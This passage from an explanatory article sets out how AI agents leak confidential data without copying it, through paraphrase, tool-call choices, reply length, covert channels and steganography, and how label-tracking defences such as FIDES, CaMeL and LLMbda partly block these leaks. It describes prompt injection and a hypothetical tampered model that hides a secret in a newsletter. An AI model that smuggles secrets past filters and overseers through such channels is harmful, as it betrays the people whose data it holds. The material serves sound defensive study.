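# How Confidential Data Leaks Through AI-Generated Text Without Being Copied

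## Labels, observers and the ways a secret can leave an agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by operating other software. It may search a mailbox, read files, browse the web and send messages. Companies let agents read confidential material because much of the work they want done depends on it. An agent can then disclose what it has read without copying any sentences. It can restate the contents in new words, or reveal them through its actions, such as contacting one company and not another, or through details such as the length of a reply.

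Computer scientists have studied such disclosures since the early 1970s under the name "information flow", and much of the vocabulary used for agents comes from that work. Information is secret when some observer of the system is not allowed to learn it. An observer is anyone who sees some effect of the agent's work, such as a person reading an email or a company whose server receives a request.

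### The agent loop

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI models that act for a user by "repeatedly calling tools in a loop". A tool is a function that the model can ask the surrounding software to run. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to look through recent emails for news of an event and write a short account of it in a text file. To do this, the agent can search the user's email, retrieve messages and write to local storage.

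Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the loop in detail. The conversation is a list of messages, each with a role that shows its origin: the developer's standing instructions, the user's task, the model's output or a tool's result. The loop then runs as follows:

1. The application sends the model the whole conversation so far, along with a description of the available tools.
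2. The model produces text, which is either an answer for the user or a structured request to call a particular tool with particular arguments.
3. If the text is a request, the application decides whether to run the tool. If it does, it adds the result to the conversation.
4. The application sends the longer conversation back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer.

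The model can act on the outside world only through the application, which can refuse a request, so the moment before a tool call is a natural place for a security check. Every tool result also stays in the conversation, so a memo the agent opened at the start of a task is still part of the model's input twenty steps later, when the model chooses which calendar to open or how much to write.

Data enters an agent through sources, such as a file it reads, and can leave through sinks, which are actions such as sending an email. Some tools are both, such as web search, which brings results in and sends the search terms out.

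Attackers exploit this arrangement through prompt injection, planting text in material that the agent will read in the hope that the model will follow it as an instruction. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an agent is vulnerable to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to content an attacker could have written, and some way to communicate with the outside. Even a request to load an image can send data to the server that hosts it, and so can a link once the user clicks it. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which people found such a route, and the vendors promptly closed almost all of them. Christodorescu and colleagues likewise find repeated failures of secure information flow in eleven case studies of real attacks on agents.

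Data can also leak without an attacker. Costa and colleagues point out that even when every input is trustworthy, a model can misread what the user wants or make an unnecessary tool call, with consequences similar to those of an attack.

### An example: the planned takeover

Suppose a manufacturing firm runs an assistant of this kind for its staff. The assistant has read a confidential memo that states whether the firm will buy a competitor, Halden. The secret is a single yes or no, and the answer is yes.

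A manager outside the deal asks the assistant to summarize the year's plans. The assistant uses none of the memo's phrases but still reveals its content by writing that the firm expects to grow by joining forces with an established rival.

The finance director asks the assistant to arrange whatever the memo requires next, and the assistant opens the booking calendar of a law firm that specialises in takeovers. If the answer in the memo had been no, the assistant would not have opened that calendar. The company that operates the calendar receives a request for a one-hour meeting that doesn't mention Halden.

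The general counsel asks what to prepare for Monday. The reply runs to a page because there is a deal. Without one, two lines would have been enough. Someone watching the encrypted connection can't read the reply but can see roughly how much data was sent.

Finally, if an attacker had tampered with the model, it might write a staff newsletter that looks ordinary to everyone but contains the answer for one reader who knows how to find it. The leak is intentional only in this last case, since in the other three the assistant is doing its job.

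### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson's three-page *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes leaks much like the calendar booking and the long reply. It considers a customer who gives data to a service program that somebody else owns. The customer wants the program to do its work without revealing the data to anyone else. Lampson called constraining the program in this way the confinement problem. He observed that a faulty service leaves the customer with wrong results as evidence, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign.

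In Lampson's most obvious examples, the service can remember the data until its owner asks for it, write it to a file in the owner's directory or send the owner a message. The bill is a less obvious channel. The service's owner must receive a copy, so the amount charged can carry information. Lampson estimates that a strict format for bills cuts this to "a few bits or tens of bits", but removing it altogether is much harder. A program can also vary how heavily it uses the machine, and another program running at the same time can detect the change in performance.

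Lampson sorted these routes into three classes. Storage channels use any place the service can write to and another program can read. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, are outputs the service must produce anyway. Covert channels are "not intended for information transfer at all", and his example is the service's effect on system load.

Total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, is sufficient to prevent leaks. Lampson dismissed it as impractical, and for an agent it would mean a model with no tools. He proposed instead that the customer determine everything the service puts into its legitimate and covert channels, and that the operating system enforce the customer's choice. That could mean slowing the program down or generating unnecessary disk activity. Where this was too inefficient, he suggested limiting how much a covert channel could carry. Steven Lipner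 replied in 1975, and lecture slides from Purdue University record his conclusion that designers can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seems to reduce performance unreasonably.

Lampson also required that a confined program keep no memory from one call to the next. Agents that store notes between conversations don't meet this condition, and Christodorescu and colleagues include an attack on ChatGPT's long-term memory among their case studies. Lampson imagined a service that might be trying to leak, but the takeover assistant can leak even when nobody involved wants it to.

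### Confidentiality labels and how they combine

File permissions determine who may open the takeover memo, and they allow the assistant to, but they don't control what it does with the contents afterwards. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003), a survey of three decades of research, also points out that access control in general restricts the release of information but not its spread. To protect a file by permissions alone, an administrator would have to give access only to programs that never leak, and permissions can't identify those programs.

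A confidentiality label marks who may learn a piece of data, and it also applies to anything derived from that data. The simplest scheme has two labels, public (L, for low) and secret (H, for high). Their order is written L ⊑ H, which means that data may move from L to H but not from H to L. Under this rule, someone may add a press release to a secret file but may not put the takeover memo in a press release.

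When a program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the lowest label that is at least as high as both of their labels. This is the join of the two labels, written ⊔. With two levels, L ⊔ L = L and L ⊔ H = H. A text that draws on both the press release and the memo is therefore secret.

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gave schemes of this kind a common mathematical form. The model has a finite set of security classes, a relation that defines when information in one class may flow into another, and a rule for classifying combined information. Denning showed that under mild assumptions these form a lattice, an ordered structure in which any two classes have a unique join. The four military levels from unclassified to top secret are one example. Another covers medical, financial and criminal records, where combined medical and financial data may go only to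 places cleared for both.

In the lattice, if information may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may also flow from A to C. Any sequence of permitted steps is therefore permitted, so a checker can examine one step at a time. By Denning's definition, information flows from one place to another whenever it affects what the second place holds, so a paraphrase counts as a flow just as a copy does.

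Organisations often need finer distinctions than public and secret. Costa and colleagues describe labels that list the people permitted to read an item. Here a shorter list is a stricter label, and the join is the intersection of the lists. In the takeover example, let the head of strategy (A), the finance director (B) and the general counsel (C) have permission to read the memo. Let the finance director, the general counsel and the head of personnel (D) have permission to read the salary file. If the assistant uses both documents to estimate the cost of merging the two workforces, the readers of the estimate are

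{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

The head of strategy is left off the list of permitted readers because the estimate could reveal salaries, and the head of personnel is left off because it could reveal the deal. The assistant may email the estimate to the finance director but may not post it in a group chat that includes the head of strategy, since everyone who can read the chat must be on the list.

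Taint tracking passes labels from inputs to everything computed from them while the system runs. In ordinary programs it can be somewhat precise, because a tracker can follow each variable. A language model takes in the whole conversation at once, and there is no exact way to tell which parts of it shaped which words of the output. Costa and colleagues' basic scheme therefore cautiously gives each model output the join of the labels on everything the model received. Once the memo is in the conversation, the assistant's next remark carries the memo's label even if the remark is unrelated to the memo.

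### Explicit and implicit flows

Denning also separated two ways in which a program can pass information on. In an explicit flow, the program directly transfers a value, or something calculated from it, to another place. In an implicit flow, the value decides whether some other operation takes place, and the outcome gives the value away. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, offer a compact example, in which x is either 0 or 1:

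`y := 1; if x = 0 then y := 0`

If x is 0, the conditional instruction runs and y becomes 0. If x is 1, the instruction does not run and y stays at 1. Either way y ends up equal to x, although no instruction copies x into y. The information passes even when the program skips the instruction, so a monitor that inspects only the instructions that run will miss the case where x is 1.

For an agent, a flow is explicit when the agent sends the secret's content, in any wording. The summary about joining forces with a rival is an explicit flow. A flow is implicit when the secret determines what the agent does and the action reveals the secret without including its content. The calendar booking is an implicit flow when the assistant enters only a date and a time, with the model's decision taking the place of the `if`. If the assistant titles the meeting "Halden purchase", the flow is explicit because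 the tool call's arguments contain the content. Making no booking also leaks information, because anyone who knows that a deal would have led to a booking can infer that there is no deal.

Common defences treat explicit and implicit flows differently. The taint tracking of Costa and colleagues enforces explicit secrecy, which rules out explicit flows but permits implicit ones. They consider noninterference, which rules out both, too restrictive for agents.

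### Side channels, covert channels and steganography

In an implicit flow, a secret leaks through the agent's choices, such as which tool it calls. In a side channel, it leaks through a physical or network by-product of carrying out those choices, such as the time a reply takes or the size of the encrypted data. The page-long reply to the general counsel leaks through a side channel when someone on the network measures its size. Costa and colleagues make the same distinction. They class the order of tool calls as an implicit flow and leave timing and the length of network packets outside their model.

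A covert channel, in the strict sense, also requires cooperation. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines it as an unintended or unauthorised channel that "two cooperating entities" use to pass information against the system's security policy without exceeding their access rights. They do this through a feature that the system's architects never meant for communication. The US standards institute, NIST, uses Shirey's wording in its own entry for *covert channel*. On this definition, a slow reply is a side channel if the delay is incidental and a covert channel if a sender varies the delay so that a receiver can read it, though an observer might measure identical delays in both cases.

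Writers often use "covert channel" much more loosely than the definition allows. Lampson kept the term for effects such as system load and gave his other examples different names, while Shirey's glossary also recognises covert storage channels. Sabelfeld and Myers count implicit flows as covert channels, along with timing, power consumption and whether a program ever finishes. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) use "behavioral covert channel" for cases where an agent's ordinary choice of web pages reveals its user's private business, even though the agent is not trying to communicate anything. Under the narrower definitions, that is an implicit flow. Readers who see the term in papers on agents should check whether the paper assumes a deliberate sender.

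Steganography hides one message inside another to conceal that the hidden message exists. *Information Hiding* (Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn, 1999) contrasts this with cryptography, which protects only a message's content. The paper classifies steganography and covert channels as separate branches of information hiding. A covert channel uses something that was never a means of communication, such as a delay, while steganography places a second message within an open and permitted one, such as the staff newsletter.

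Steganography differs from an explicit flow such as the leaky summary because an ordinary reader does not find the secret even by studying the text closely. Petitcolas and colleagues tentatively propose that a system is secure if an opponent who knows how the method works, but lacks the key, finds no grounds even to suspect a hidden message. Many historical methods did not meet that standard. Their survey recounts how a First World War censor changed a cable from "Father is dead" to "Father is deceased", and the reply gave grounds for suspicion by asking whether Father was dead or deceased.

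### Who can observe an agent

Whether any of these effects is a leak depends on who can observe it. Sabelfeld and Myers give the example of smart cards, which draw their power from the terminal that reads them. An untrusted terminal can measure how much power a card uses, so a program that is secure in theory may leak its secrets when it runs on a card. They conclude that a confidentiality claim is meaningful only relative to a model of what attackers and users can observe. Five observers matter for agents.

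| Observer | What it sees | In the takeover example |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient of a reply, email or document | The full text, its length and the wait before it arrived | The manager reads the summary of the year's plans |
| Tool provider | Each call to its own tool, with the arguments and the time | The calendar company receives a booking request |
| Website | Which pages the agent requests, how often, in what order and when | Halden's site records a run of visits to its investor pages |
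| Network operator or eavesdropper | Which sites the agent contacts, and the size and timing of encrypted traffic | A long reply crosses the network where a short one would have done |
| Another tenant of the same machine | Changes in speed and traces in shared hardware | A stranger's program slows down while the assistant drafts the long reply |

Most people think of the recipient as the observer, and a filter on outgoing text is meant to control what the recipient sees. Such a filter has little to detect when the observer is a tool provider or a website. The calendar company can draw its conclusion from a request that contains nothing confidential, because it already knows what kind of law firm it serves. Costa and colleagues include these observers in their threat model and note that even a web search can have publicly visible effects through a site's visitor statistics. They also assume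 that adversaries do not directly see the exchanges between the application and the model. An operator who rents a model from another company relies on that assumption, because the whole conversation goes to that company's servers.

Network observers include internet service providers, VPN operators and the servers that translate site names into addresses. Encryption hides the words from them but leaves other features exposed. Liang and colleagues cite earlier studies that inferred private information from the sequence of sites an agent visited, from encrypted traffic between users and cloud agents, and from the size and timing of packets. These methods all require a privileged position on the network, but a website can observe an agent without one because the agent visits it.

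An observer can run on the same machine as its target because cloud companies run several customers' programs on shared hardware. Lampson described this observer as a concurrently running program that watches the system's performance. *Your Model Is Leaking* (2026) cites research that applies the idea to language models, through timing side channels in systems that serve models to many users, and through the processor's cache, a small shared store of recently used data, when a model runs on a local computer.

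## What label tracking proves and what it leaves open

Tool providers and websites learn about an agent from the calls it makes, and the application can refuse a call before it runs. Costa and colleagues built FIDES, a system that tracks labels through the agent loop and uses fixed rules, rather than a model's judgment, to decide whether to allow each call. They also state mathematically what this tracking guarantees. The guarantee doesn't cover every leak in the takeover example, and the calendar booking shows why.

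### The tracking loop

Each label in FIDES has two parts. The first records integrity, with T for data from trusted sources and U for data that an outsider could have written. Anything that draws on both kinds of data is labeled U. The second part records confidentiality, either as L (low) or H (high), or as a list of permitted readers.

Suppose the finance director asks the assistant to arrange whatever the memo requires next. The loop then runs as follows:

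1. Every message enters the conversation with a label. The director's request starts as (T, L), the default for user messages. The tool that opens the memo labels its contents (T, H).
2. The planner, the part of the program that manages the conversation, joins the labels of all the messages so far. With the memo included, the conversation's label is (T, L) ⊔ (T, H) = (T, H).
3. The application sends the conversation to the model and attaches the conversation's label to the model's output. If the output is a request to book a meeting, the choice of tool gets a label, and so does each argument, such as the date.
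4. The application checks these labels against a policy.
5. If the call passes, the application runs the tool. The result takes the join of the labels on the call, on its arguments and on any stored data the tool may have read. It then enters the conversation as a new message.

In the published algorithm, a failed check ends the run. The version that Costa and colleagues tested notifies the model of the refusal instead, and the model can try something else.

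They describe two basic policies. The trusted-action rule permits a consequential call, such as a bank transfer, only if its labels are all T. The confidentiality rule permits a call to send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may also read the data. This condition is written S ⊑ R, where S is the set of people permitted to read the data, R is the set of people who can read the channel, and ⊑ means that S includes everyone in R.

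A developer can require both rules or accept either one. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, accept either for tools that send data out. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies the same two policies to a command shell for agents, explains that data can then reach unauthorised readers, but only when no adversary influenced the call. Costa and colleagues justify this by assuming that a breach of confidentiality in a trusted context is intentional. This assumption is reasonable for a defence against prompt injection, but it does little to protect the takeover firm. The request and the memo are both trusted, so the either-or policy would let the assistant email the memo to anyone, even by mistake.

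FIDES also treats replies to the user as inconsequential by default, so the summary that tips off the manager would pass unchecked. Costa and colleagues note that a developer can move the check earlier to cover replies. Some flows remain even with that change and with the confidentiality rule applied to every outgoing call. Two formal properties help to identify them.

### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, proposed noninterference as a way to state what a secure system must not allow. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Their formal test takes a history of commands, w, and deletes every command that the first group, G, issued. Any user u in the other group must see the same output either way:

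⟦w⟧ᵤ = ⟦p_G(w)⟧ᵤ

Here p_G(w) is the shortened history. In one of their examples, the commands are those that create, change or delete a certain file. If these commands do not interfere with u, and the file did not exist at the start, the system will always report to u that the file does not exist, whatever anyone else has done to it.

Later work usually varies the secret data instead of deleting commands. Let d_yes and d_no be two copies of everything the takeover assistant can access, identical except that the memo says yes in one and no in the other. An outside observer who sees only the public parts cannot tell them apart, which is written d_yes =_L d_no. An agent A satisfies noninterference if, for every pair of data stores d₁ and d₂,

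d₁ =_L d₂ implies Obs(A, d₁) = Obs(A, d₂)

where Obs(A, d) is everything the observer sees when the agent starts from d. In words, changing only the secrets must change nothing visible.

The result depends on what Obs includes. Goguen and Meseguer assume that their output function captures all the information the system gives a user, and they leave aside whatever users learn by other means. An analyst who leaves reply times out of Obs could therefore prove noninterference for an agent that reveals the memo by answering slowly.

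### Explicit secrecy

Programmers have long used taint trackers that ignore control flow, the choice of which instructions run. *Explicit Secrecy* (Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, 2016) proposes a definition of what such tools guarantee. The definition separates a system into data and control, and requires security only for how data moves.

Costa and colleagues apply it to agents. Each step of a run either changes the data store or leaves it alone. Chaining the steps together gives a function g, which describes what this particular sequence of calls does to any data store it starts from. An agent satisfies explicit secrecy if, whenever a run from d₁ produces g, then for every d₂,

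d₁ =_L d₂ implies g(d₁) =_L g(d₂)

If you replay exactly the same steps on a data store that differs only in its secrets, the public parts must come out the same. The agent doesn't choose its steps again during the replay.

The booking with the takeover lawyers, which the calendar company can see, shows the difference.

| Starting data | The agent chooses its own steps | Replay of the steps from the "yes" run |
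|---|---|---|
| Memo says yes | A booking appears | A booking appears |
| Memo says no | No booking appears | A booking appears |

Noninterference requires the two entries in the middle column to match. They differ, so the assistant violates it. Explicit secrecy requires the entries in the right-hand column to match, and they do. Replaying the "no" run also gives matching results, since it leaves the calendar empty in both cases, so the assistant satisfies explicit secrecy.

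A program can satisfy noninterference and still violate explicit secrecy, so explicit secrecy is not simply a weaker form of noninterference. Schoepe and colleagues show this with a short program. In a version of it for the takeover example, software fills in a public form. If the memo's answer is "no", the software copies that answer onto the form, and otherwise it types "no". The form always reads "no", so noninterference holds. But replaying the copying step when the memo's answer is "yes" would put "yes" on the form, so explicit secrecy fails. A taint tracker would reject the program for the same reason.

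Schoepe and colleagues also prove, for a simple programming language, that if a program satisfies explicit secrecy, an observer who already knows which way every branch went learns nothing more from its output. This guarantee is useful when the branches reveal little, but in the takeover example the branch reveals the whole secret.

The formal guarantee for FIDES is also narrower than its label checks. If the assistant titled the meeting "Halden purchase", the confidentiality rule would block the call because the title carries the memo's label. But in Costa and colleagues' definition of g, the arguments of each call stay fixed during the replay. Both data stores would then contain a meeting called "Halden purchase", so the title would not count as a leak under that definition.

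This happens because they treat the conversation as control rather than data, although it contains the memo once the assistant has read it. Schoepe and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, counting everything that directly contains secrets as data. They also warn that if everything counts as control, every program passes. The formal property of FIDES covers what tools do to stored data. Protection against a model that rewords a secret comes from the rule that the model's output inherits the labels of its input.

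### Where the implicit flow survives

In the simplest FIDES planner, every argument takes the label of the model output that contains it. After the assistant has read the memo, even the date and time of a meeting carry the label H. The calendar company is not allowed to read the memo, so the confidentiality rule blocks the booking. But a call with no arguments would still pass, because there would be no argument labels for the rule to check.

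The full version of FIDES labels data more finely so that agents can complete more tasks. It can keep a tool's result in a variable, which the model can use by name without reading. Suppose the assistant fetched the law firm's free hours from a public website, stored them in a variable and then read the memo. Its request now looks like this:

`book{T,H}( hour{U,L} )`

The H on `book` means that a secret may have influenced the decision to call. The L on `hour` means that the data being sent is public. The confidentiality rule checks only the argument, so it permits the call. The trusted-action rule checks the label on `book`, but only its T or U half. It could still block the call because `hour` is untrusted, but Costa and colleagues also allow finer policies in which a trusted call may carry untrusted arguments. Neither rule checks whether the decision to call depended on a secret, so the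 implicit flow remains possible.

Kolluri and colleagues give each tool one limit for the label on the decision to call it, π_f, and another for each argument, π_i. Their rule for sending data sets only π_d = (⊤, R), where d is the data sent, R is the set of recipients and ⊤ means that any integrity label is acceptable. It sets no limit on the decision or on the argument that names the recipients. A developer could add the limit π_f = (⊤, R), which would block any call that depended on information the recipients may not know. The assistant could then no longer book the lawyers, even though the finance director had asked it to.

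Limits on calls cannot cover a decision to make no call, because the check runs only when the model requests a call. If an assistant reads "no" and does nothing, the check doesn't run.

A refusal can also be visible. Suppose the director asks the assistant to arrange what the memo requires and then post the canteen menu. If a refused booking ends the run, the menu appears only when the memo doesn't require a booking. Notifying the model of the refusal avoids this problem, but the model then takes the refusal into account when choosing its next step.

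Such a leak reveals at most one bit per run, the answer to a yes-or-no question, but repeated runs can reveal more. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies this problem in CaMeL, an agent system in which a model writes a program and an interpreter tracks labels as the program runs. When a run fails, a loop outside the interpreter starts another attempt. The loop does not track labels, so an adversary who could steer the attempts could extract an entire secret one bit at a time.

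### Timing, chance and the order of calls

Costa and colleagues concede that the order of tool calls can leak limited information. Their model also leaves out timing and packet length, so the page-long reply to the general counsel could reveal the deal to an eavesdropper even if every tool call passed its checks.

Their proof setting also assumes that the model is deterministic, meaning it always returns the same output for the same conversation, but deployed models usually choose their words partly at random. Schoepe and colleagues note that explicit secrecy extends to such systems if the definition tracks sets of possible results. But these sets leave out how likely each result is, and those probabilities can also reveal a secret. Suppose the assistant books the lawyers 90 percent of the time when there is a deal and 10 percent of the time when there isn't. The set of possible results is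 the same in both cases, but an observer who initially thought there was a 50 percent chance of a deal would be 90 percent sure of it after seeing a booking.

For an agent that behaves randomly, noninterference therefore has to compare probabilities, which makes it hard to test from outside. *PACE* (2026), which describes a system for checking agents' tool calls, uses probabilistic noninterference as a standard but doesn't claim to meet it. It also points out that a finite number of runs cannot conclusively show a violation. If a tester ran the assistant a hundred times with each version of the memo, the question would remain open whether or not they found a difference.

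### Whether noninterference is too restrictive

Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy over noninterference, which they argue would in effect forbid any call that might change something public after any call that might have read a secret. Under that rule, an assistant that opened the memo could not use a public website for the rest of the task.

Experience gives this argument some support. *We are Family* (Balliu, Schoepe and Sabelfeld, 2017) describes full information-flow control as having formal guarantees but "limited practical impact", in contrast to lightweight taint tracking. Even without noninterference, strict labels make agents less useful, because labels only become stricter as a task goes on, a problem known as "label creep". In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) varied the structure of agent systems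 and measured how much usefulness they lost to label creep. Some structural features correlated closely with the loss, with rank correlations of up to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. Better design reduced the loss but could not fully prevent it, so they conclude that such systems also need ways to declassify data.

Tracking control flow correctly is also difficult. CaMeL attempts it, and blocks an email when the decision to send it depends directly on a secret. But Garby and colleagues found that its interpreter raises a variable's label only on the branch that runs. A program can therefore leak a secret by leaving a variable unchanged, a kind of leak that J. S. Fenton described in 1974. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that an extension of CaMeL to several cooperating agents has the same flaw.

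Noninterference itself, however, forbids only public calls that depend on the secret. An assistant that reads the memo and then posts the canteen menu satisfies noninterference if it would have posted the same menu whatever the memo said. The broader ban that Costa and colleagues describe arises because their tracker gives one label to the whole conversation and cannot distinguish outputs that depended on the memo from those that didn't.

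Garby and colleagues show that a different design can avoid some of this loss. LLMbda is a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. A program can copy the conversation, use the copy for one job and then discard it. The assistant could read the memo and draft advice for the general counsel in a copy, then return to the main conversation, which remains public. The advice keeps its secret label, but the menu stays unlabeled. The language also applies the memo's label to anything computed in a branch that was chosen based on the memo's contents.

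They prove that every program in LLMbda satisfies a probabilistic form of noninterference, and the proof assistant Lean has checked the proof. Let μ_yes and μ_no give the probability of each visible result under the two versions of the memo, leaving out runs that never finish or that the system blocks. The property requires a single distribution ω, with a total probability of at most 1, such that

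μ_yes ≤ ω and μ_no ≤ ω for every visible result.

If every run finishes, μ_yes and μ_no must be identical. If some runs do not finish, the two can differ, but the statistical distance between them, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most the average of the probabilities of not finishing for yes and for no. If the system blocks a tenth of the runs when the answer is yes and none when it is no, the distance is at most 0.05. The property does not prevent an observer from learning something from the blocked runs. It also doesn't cover timing, because it concerns the results of a program.

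Garby and colleagues also tested an agent written in LLMbda on 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for testing prompt injection. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, it completed 36 of 48 attempts. CaMeL completed 32 with its policy checks switched off and 18 with them on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks on the LLMbda agent succeeded. These results show that an agent can do useful work in a language with a noninterference theorem. They are weaker evidence about confidentiality, because the attacks tested whether planted instructions could misdirect the agent, not whether its visible actions would reveal a secret. The agent could also mark some untrusted data as trusted, and it completed fewer tasks without that option.

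For some tasks, no improvement in tracking would help. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if no single sequence of tool calls and final answer solves it for every possible state of the data. Arranging what the memo requires is such a task, since a booking is needed only if the answer is yes. If the calendar company can see the booking, any agent that does the task correctly in both cases must violate noninterference. An LLMbda program whose booking tool accepted only public data would refuse to make the booking. Costa and colleagues classify 5 percent of AgentDojo's office tasks as data-dependent, along with 10 percent of its travel tasks and about 43 percent of its banking and messaging tasks. Only some of these would conflict with noninterference, because often the data that decides the action is not secret or outsiders cannot see the action.

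Their argument therefore holds when a secret has to determine a visible action, but it is too pessimistic about tasks where the two can be kept separate.

### When one leaked decision is too many

The case for explicit secrecy is stronger for some secrets than for others, because it relies partly on decisions revealing little. If the agent has read a long contract, an outsider who learns which calendar it opened still knows almost nothing about the terms. But the takeover memo contains only one yes-or-no fact, so a single booking can reveal everything in it. The same would be true of whether a company is about to close a factory, or whether an employee is under investigation.

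The argument for noninterference is stronger when an attacker can influence the agent. Schoepe and colleagues warn that ignoring implicit flows is especially unsafe with malicious code, because the attacker chooses which flows to exploit. Costa and colleagues defend ignoring them by pointing out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a privacy monitor for phones, make the same compromise. But programmers write an ordinary phone app's branches in advance, and an auditor can inspect them, whereas a language model can make any call depend on anything it has read. Garby and colleagues argue that explicit secrecy is weakest in systems like this, where data and control are interchangeable and an attacker can leak data efficiently through control flow.

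Several recent systems nevertheless do not establish noninterference. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes software for running agents with restricted permissions. The software joins labels cautiously, but the paper states that it does not establish noninterference. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an exception called ACE, which has machine-checked noninterference results within its own model.

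A firm that cannot accept even one leaked decision could apply noninterference generally and make narrow exceptions. *AgentSecBench* (2026) defines a related property for prompt injection, "noninterference with permitted leakage", which fixes in advance what an agent may reveal and requires that an attacker be unable to change anything else. For the takeover memo, the permitted leakage could be a single meeting with the lawyers. Agent libOS allows releases this narrow. Each is valid once, for a particular sender, destination and content.

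Someone still has to authorise the exception. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends that when a secret determines how often a loop runs, the system should block calls that change anything outside it or ask the user to confirm them. Kolluri and colleagues also send calls that break the rules to a person for approval. They decided against letting the agent ask a person to lower the confidentiality label on a piece of data, because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. Approving each call separately suits the takeover better, since the finance director can approve one meeting without making the memo public. The approver must already have permission to read the memo, because a request to approve a meeting with takeover lawyers reveals the deal.

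## Counting a leak in bits

A firm that permits one meeting with the takeover lawyers accepts a leak and needs a way to judge its size. Computer scientists measure leaks in bits, starting from the idea that the information leaked equals an observer's initial uncertainty about a secret minus the uncertainty that remains. But uncertainty can be measured in more than one way, and *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) shows that the choice of measure can change which of two programs looks more dangerous.

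### Mutual information and min-entropy leakage

The older measure uses Shannon entropy, which is roughly the average number of bits it takes to state the secret as efficiently as possible. For a secret S with possible values s,

H(S) = Σ P(s) · log₂(1/P(s)).

Sixteen equally likely values have an entropy of 4 bits. Let O be what the observer sees, and let H(S | O) be the entropy that remains, on average, once the observer has seen it. The leak is the difference between the two, called the mutual information:

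I(S; O) = H(S) − H(S | O).

Smith proposed a second measure, based on the chance that an observer who gets one guess will guess correctly. Before the observation, this chance is V(S), the probability of the likeliest value. Afterwards it is V(S | O), the chance that the best guess is right, averaged over everything the observer might see. The min-entropy leakage is

log₂( V(S | O) / V(S) ),

so each bit doubles the observer's chance.

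Suppose the takeover memo named one of sixteen companies, all equally likely. An observer who learns whether the name falls in the first half of an alphabetical list has eight candidates left, and the chance of a correct guess rises from 1/16 to 2/16. No other yes-or-no answer does better on average. If the observer instead learns whether the target is Halden, a "yes" identifies the company but comes only one time in sixteen, and a "no" leaves fifteen candidates. The average chance of a correct guess is (1/16 × 1) + (15/16 × 1/15), which is again 2/16. Four answers that each halve the list identify the company.

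In the running example, the memo says only whether the firm will buy Halden. If the assistant books the lawyers when the answer is yes and not otherwise, the observer's chance of guessing the answer rises from 1/2 to 1. This also leaks one bit, which here is the whole secret.

| Secret and observation | Best guess before | Best guess after | Min-entropy leakage | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
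| One of 16 companies; which half of the list | 1/16 | 2/16 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| One of 16 companies; whether it is Halden | 1/16 | 2/16 | 1 bit | 0.34 bits |
| One of 16 companies; four halving answers | 1/16 | 1 | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| Deal or no deal; a booking only if there is a deal | 1/2 | 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Deal or no deal; a booking 90% of the time with a deal and 10% without | 1/2 | 9/10 | 0.85 bits | 0.53 bits |

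Both measures depend on what the observer believed beforehand. With the unreliable booking in the last row, if the observer was already 90 percent sure of a deal, the min-entropy leakage is zero, because "deal" remains a best guess whether or not a booking appears. But seeing no booking should lower the observer's confidence from 90 percent to 50 percent, and the mutual information is 0.21 bits. Zero min-entropy leakage therefore doesn't always mean noninterference.

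Analysts who don't want to assume a prior belief can use the channel capacity, the largest mutual information that any prior belief would produce. Smith proves that when all secrets are equally likely and the secret fully determines the output, the min-entropy leakage and the channel capacity both equal log₂ of the number of possible outputs. Researchers have also estimated the channel capacity for web agents' browsing.

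### Two programs with similar averages

Smith argues against mutual information by comparing two short programs. In both, the secret is a random 64-bit key. The first program publishes the whole key if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise publishes the number 1. The second always publishes the last nine bits of the key.

The mutual information is about 8.17 bits for the first program and 9 bits for the second, so the second leaks slightly more by this measure. But the first program reveals the entire key one time in eight, while the second leaves 55 bits unknown, giving an observer about a one in 36 quadrillion chance of guessing the key. Min-entropy leakage shows this difference clearly, at about 61 bits for the first program and 9 bits for the second.

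Mutual information doesn't capture the difference because it is an average. Revealing 64 bits an eighth of the time contributes 8 bits, and the other cases add very little. An agent that usually withholds a password but prints it in one conversation out of eight would have a similarly low average.

Min-entropy leakage can also be nearly equal for programs that pose different risks. Smith describes a third program that always publishes everything except the last three bits of the key. Its min-entropy leakage is almost the same as the first program's, although it never reveals the whole key. An attacker with several guesses would prefer the third program. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the first may be more dangerous, because the attacker can tell when it has revealed the whole key and wait until then to guess. Smith concludes that a single number can't capture every threat, but defends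 the one-guess measure as a useful foundation.

### Releasing small answers

FIDES, the label-tracking system of Costa and colleagues, uses size more roughly. Once FIDES has stored a document in a variable, the main model can send a question about the document to a separate model without tools and specify the form of the answer. The software then restricts the separate model's output to that form.

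Costa and colleagues order these forms by how much information they can carry:

yes or no ⊑ a choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text

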